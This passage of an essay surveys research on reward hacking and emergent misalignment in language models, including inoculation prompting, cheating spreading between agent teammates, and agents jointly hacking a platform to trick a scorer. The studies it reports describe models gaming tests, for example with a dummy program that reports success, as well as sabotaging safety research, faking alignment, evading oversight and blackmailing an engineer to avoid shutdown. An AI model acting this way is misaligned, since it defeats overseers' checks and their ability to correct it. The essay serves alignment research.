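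Distillation doesn't support the strong claim either. It can show that a small model is able to learn a skill from a teacher model, but somebody had to train the teacher first, and companies at the frontier have no better model to copy. If they gave up reinforcement learning, their rivals would soon run out of better models to distill from.

One practical advantage of copying is that developers can inspect a fixed set of solutions before training on it. Suppose 95 percent of a teacher's accepted solutions are right and 5 percent only fool the tests. Unless someone removes the bad ones, the student will learn both in about the same proportions. An inspector can catch a program that returns the expected answers without computing anything, but may miss one that fails only on cases the tests leave out.

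## Misbehaviour in trained models and the training behind it

A model that copies a teacher's solutions can learn to cheat without ever receiving a reward, which counts against the view that reinforcement learning is the source of danger. If that view is right, training with rewards that a model can game should cause misbehaviour beyond the gaming itself, while training on examples should teach at most the faults in the examples. Experiments since 2025 partly support the first prediction and contradict the second.

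### Rewards that a model can game

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, tested the first prediction in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They described ways to cheat on programming tasks to a pretrained model, either in its prompt or in invented articles and blog posts that they trained it on. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic used to train its real models, where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and, at about the same point in training, began to do things that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious people, trying to sabotage safety research and pretending to share its trainers' aims.

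Three remedies worked. The first was to stop the model from cheating at all, which MONA also attempts for cheats that take several steps. The second was to make the safety training more varied. The third, *inoculation prompting*, was to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but it mostly doesn't develop the wider misbehaviour. At the help desk, this would mean telling the model that closing tickets unread is fine for this exercise, so that it no longer counts as betraying the company.

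*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently found that misalignment rose when models began to reward hack, and that models trained with inoculation prompts scored about the same as models that never learned to hack. Training a model beforehand on documents saying that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour did not protect it, even though the model then defended that belief in debates. Inoculation prompting changes only the prompt, not the reward or the rewarded behaviour, so if it prevents most of the harm, the reward cannot be the whole explanation.

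*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, because outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's models or training environments. The models were trained on programming-contest problems with three built-in cheats. When the prompt described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them under most settings. When the models knew about the cheats only from some 70,000 synthetic documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

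The wider misbehaviour was patchy. These are four of the more misaligned runs:

| Model | Source of knowledge about the cheats | Average misalignment over six tests | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Olmo, 7 billion parameters** | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| **Olmo, 32 billion** | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| **Olmo, 7 billion** | Documents | 12.8% | 65% |
| **Olmo, 32 billion** | Documents | 6.3% | 25% |

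One test accounts for most of the highest average. Without the test about framing a colleague, 12.8 percent would fall to about 2.4.

Golechha and colleagues also trained control models the same way, but with the cheats disabled. The larger Olmo model that had learned from documents was significantly more misaligned than its control, which points to the cheating as the cause rather than reinforcement learning in general. The smaller model's result was less clear, partly because its control had become slightly more misaligned. In two of the four models, misalignment rose after training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues saw no such rise. Some of the misalignment in the open models may therefore come from supervised training.

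Other researchers left out the documents and let two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, discover cheats in a wide range of coding environments. Both learned to cheat often, and they also cheated more than before on some unfamiliar tasks. GPT-OSS learned to replace a system program with a dummy that reported success whatever the tests found. But both models scored about zero on the same six misalignment tests, apart from one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. Warning the models during training that cheating was evil made no difference. The researchers acknowledge that their training may have been too short, or too narrow because nearly all of it was programming. A commenter recalled several private attempts that had also failed to produce wider misalignment, so published results may make the effect look more common than it is.

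### Explaining the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another jointly hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the research groups METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how an automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

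Yoshua Bengio blames incidents of this kind on imitation and rewards for results, both of which his Scientist AI is meant to avoid. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he argues that models pick up goals from the people whose writing they imitate, and that after reinforcement learning they keep acting as if they will be rewarded. Agents whose goals overlap then have reason to cooperate. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding ways to achieve their goals, so Bengio expects the misbehaviour to become more severe unless developers change how they train models.

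Steven Byrnes puts more of the blame on rewards. Byrnes thinks language models get a good deal of ordinary human decency from imitating people, and that training them with rewards to make them more capable gradually dilutes it. This would explain why current models are usually pleasant but sometimes ruthless in pursuit of a score. Byrnes does not know how fast the dilution happens and accepts that inoculation prompting can limit the damage. But if most of a model's ability still comes from imitation, and reward training has already caused obvious problems, Byrnes expects much more reward training to cause worse ones.

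Both explanations fit an agent that tries to trick its scorer. Deciding between them would require training records that outsiders rarely see. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants independent investigators of AI misbehaviour to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced it. An incident involving a finished product cannot show whether they did, because the product has been through every stage of training.

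### Bad examples without rewards

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning can also cause broad misbehaviour, which they called *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither secure code nor insecure code presented as teaching material had this effect. As with inoculation prompting, the harm depended on what the behaviour implied about the assistant. An assistant that slips flaws into a customer's program seems to wish the customer ill, but it can write the same flaws for a security lesson and still seem helpful.

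*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect with wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

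They also found a pattern of activity inside the network associated with toxic characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Fine-tuning therefore seems to bring out a kind of character that the model had already learned from its pretraining text. Training on just 200 harmless examples completely removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, whereas the inner optimisers that theorists worry about would hide their aims and resist correction.

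*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) raises the possibility that fine-tuning might also cause misbehaviour by making the model forget its safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues got similar results from a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. This version misbehaved on 7 percent of the test before it was fine-tuned on the bad advice, but only in a few narrow areas.

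A less prominent result from Wang and colleagues is more encouraging for supporters of imitation. The bad code and advice in these experiments came from language models. When the researchers fine-tuned on data written by people instead, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The safety argument for imitation assumes human demonstrators, so experiments with bad examples written by models are a poor test of it, though they are a better test of the current practice of training on large amounts of text from other models.

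Supervised training can teach reward hacking directly. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on examples of cheating that did only minor harm. Successful cheating on tasks where it would do serious harm then rose from 28 to 78 percent. When the models were fine-tuned only on tasks without oversight, the rate of cheating that required evading oversight rose from 23 to 50 percent. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably made it easier for the cheating to generalize.

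Developers can't always find harmful training examples by reading them. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code, then used it as a teacher model to write sequences of numbers. They discarded any sequence containing numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences, which looked harmless, could still make a student model misaligned.

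An older case is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which in early 2023 threatened some users and told a reporter that it loved him. Byrnes says that Microsoft trained Sydney by pretraining and supervised fine-tuning alone, but his source is an online comment by Gwern, not Microsoft, so the case is weak evidence. If this is true, a system trained purely by imitation behaved very badly after its public release. Byrnes still sees a difference in kind, because Sydney's outbursts resembled those of an unstable person, whereas recent agents pursue a score methodically. But Sydney could do little except talk and lacked the skill to carry out a long plan, so its behaviour can't show whether its training would have led it to make such plans if it had been able to.

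### Copying a teammate

Cheating can spread between models without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that each included one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and the instructions forbade cheating to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. When working alone, 7 percent of agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94 percent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

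The models' parameters stayed fixed throughout, so the cause was something in the text they read. Vaid offers two explanations. The label may act as permission, or the record may supply a method that works when every honest attempt has failed. There is evidence for both:

| What the agents saw | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| Agents in teams: an empty record, and nothing about which code is accepted | 4 of 68 |
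| Lone agents: an empty record, plus a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 30 of 68 |
| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| Teammates' cheats after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all of them | 59 of 172 |

The second row shows the effect of permission without any example to copy. The last row suggests that a method can spread even after a reviewer has condemned it.

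This is imitation of the context. People do something similar when they see colleagues break a rule and get away with it, so an accurate imitator of people might do it too. Imitation also makes a large workforce of copies riskier than one would estimate by assuming that each copy chooses independently. In networks of 256 agents where the record had no labels, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. In smaller teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 after one honest agent posted a warning and 2 after a second warning.

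Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Since Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, training with rewards doesn't make this kind of copying inevitable. But Vaid tested finished models, not models trained only to imitate people, so the copying could come from imitation, from rewards for passing tests, or from both. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying teammates' hacks far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of companies may depend on the task.

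### Rewards and examples that improve conduct

Reinforcement learning can also make a model behave better. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5 percent of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations that rewarded 15 traits, such as honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible steps. A baseline model was trained for the same amount on only the usual data. The model trained with the new conversations beat the baseline on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit to users, and did significantly worse on three. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

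The improvement spread across subjects, much as emergent misalignment does. When the new conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests, most of them measuring things like deception and cheating in code. Its score for avoiding reward hacks on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

A control experiment shows that the improvement depended on what the reward measured. Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same method to train another model on the same 5 percent of conversations, but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the 15 traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven.

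The better-behaved model also refused more often. Refusals rose from 13.2 to 23.9 percent on the alignment tests and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday chats. The extra refusals don't explain all of the gains, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only answers where neither model refused.

These results show that a small share of well-chosen rewards can push a model towards decency, but they do not refute Byrnes. The dilution claim is about rewards that build capability, and both models received plenty of standard reinforcement learning. The study compares the two models at the end of training and does not measure how much decency the standard reinforcement learning removed from either.

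Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned the improved model on bad medical advice. Its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through this reinforcement learning. The comparison does not show whether the rewarded traits made the model harder to corrupt or whether any long period of reinforcement learning would have had the same effect. If long training makes a model's existing character more durable, it would also make a bad one harder to correct.

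Anthropic's researchers traced an earlier failure to a different cause. In fictional tests, models from the Claude 4 family sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered whether rewards had encouraged this, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which was chat without tool use. In their account, the model fell back on what its pretraining text had taught it to expect from an AI in a dramatic story. For example, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. On this account, the bad behaviour came from imitating fiction about machines rather than records of how people behave.

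Supervised training reduced the problem. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also explained its values lowered it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1 percent. A set 28 times smaller worked equally well, although it contained only conversations in which the AI advised users about their own ethical dilemmas. Separately, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

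The benefits of the documents survived later reinforcement learning, and conduct kept improving. This is some evidence against rapid dilution, but the experiment rewarded harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. A direct test of Byrnes's claim would train the same model for increasingly long periods on ordinary coding and research tasks, and measure its conduct outside those tasks at each stage.

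### Experiments that vary the method

Misbehaviour is hard to attribute to one stage of training, because each stage changes what the model learns from the next. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described different principles, then gave both identical alignment fine-tuning. The models came to hold different values, which the fine-tuning alone could not explain.

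Rewards from different training stages also interact. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained small agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze, and then trained most of them to reach a different object. After the second stage, the agents still tended to favour features of the first object, even when those features no longer earned a reward. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably. Mazes are much simpler than language, but a developer who finds a bad habit in a finished language model also has difficulty working out which stage produced it.

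The supervised experiments fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code after it had already been trained on human preferences. They show that bad examples can trigger broad misbehaviour without new rewards, but not that a model with no history of rewards would react the same way.

A few comparisons come closer to isolating the method:

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What else differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
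| **Wang and colleagues: bad answers as examples or as the target of rewards** | Four subjects | The model: GPT-4o or o3-mini | Broad misalignment with both methods |
| **Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b: insecure code as examples, or rewards that allowed cheating** | The starting models | The behaviour that each model learned | Broad misalignment only after supervised training |
| **Kutasov and colleagues: good conduct as examples or as the target of rewards** | The sets of prompts | Details of the training | Similar improvements |

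None of these comparisons suggests that reinforcement learning is uniquely dangerous. In the second, supervised training did more harm, though this may be because writing insecure code implies malice towards the user, while cheating on a test implies only laziness or ambition. Wang and colleagues also found that rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for real reward hacks on coding tasks made it more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. The kind of harm may therefore depend on the training method and the task, even when the amount of harm is similar.

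Wang and colleagues found one difference between the methods. When they trained o3-mini with reinforcement learning, versions without safety training became much more misaligned than safety-trained versions, but safety training made no meaningful difference when they used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o. This is likely because rewards can only strengthen answers the model already gives, so its initial behaviour matters more than when a dataset supplies the answers.

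A cleaner experiment would start with a model that had only been pretrained. Researchers would collect its attempts at tasks with faulty scoring, fine-tune one copy on the attempts that passed, and train another copy by reinforcement learning. The two methods can be identical for the first round, and would differ only as the second copy kept making new attempts and finding better ways to cheat. The researchers would need to compare the copies when they cheated equally often, because otherwise greater skill at cheating would look like a stronger tendency to misbehave. The Olmo models would suit this experiment, since their developers publish versions from each stage of training.
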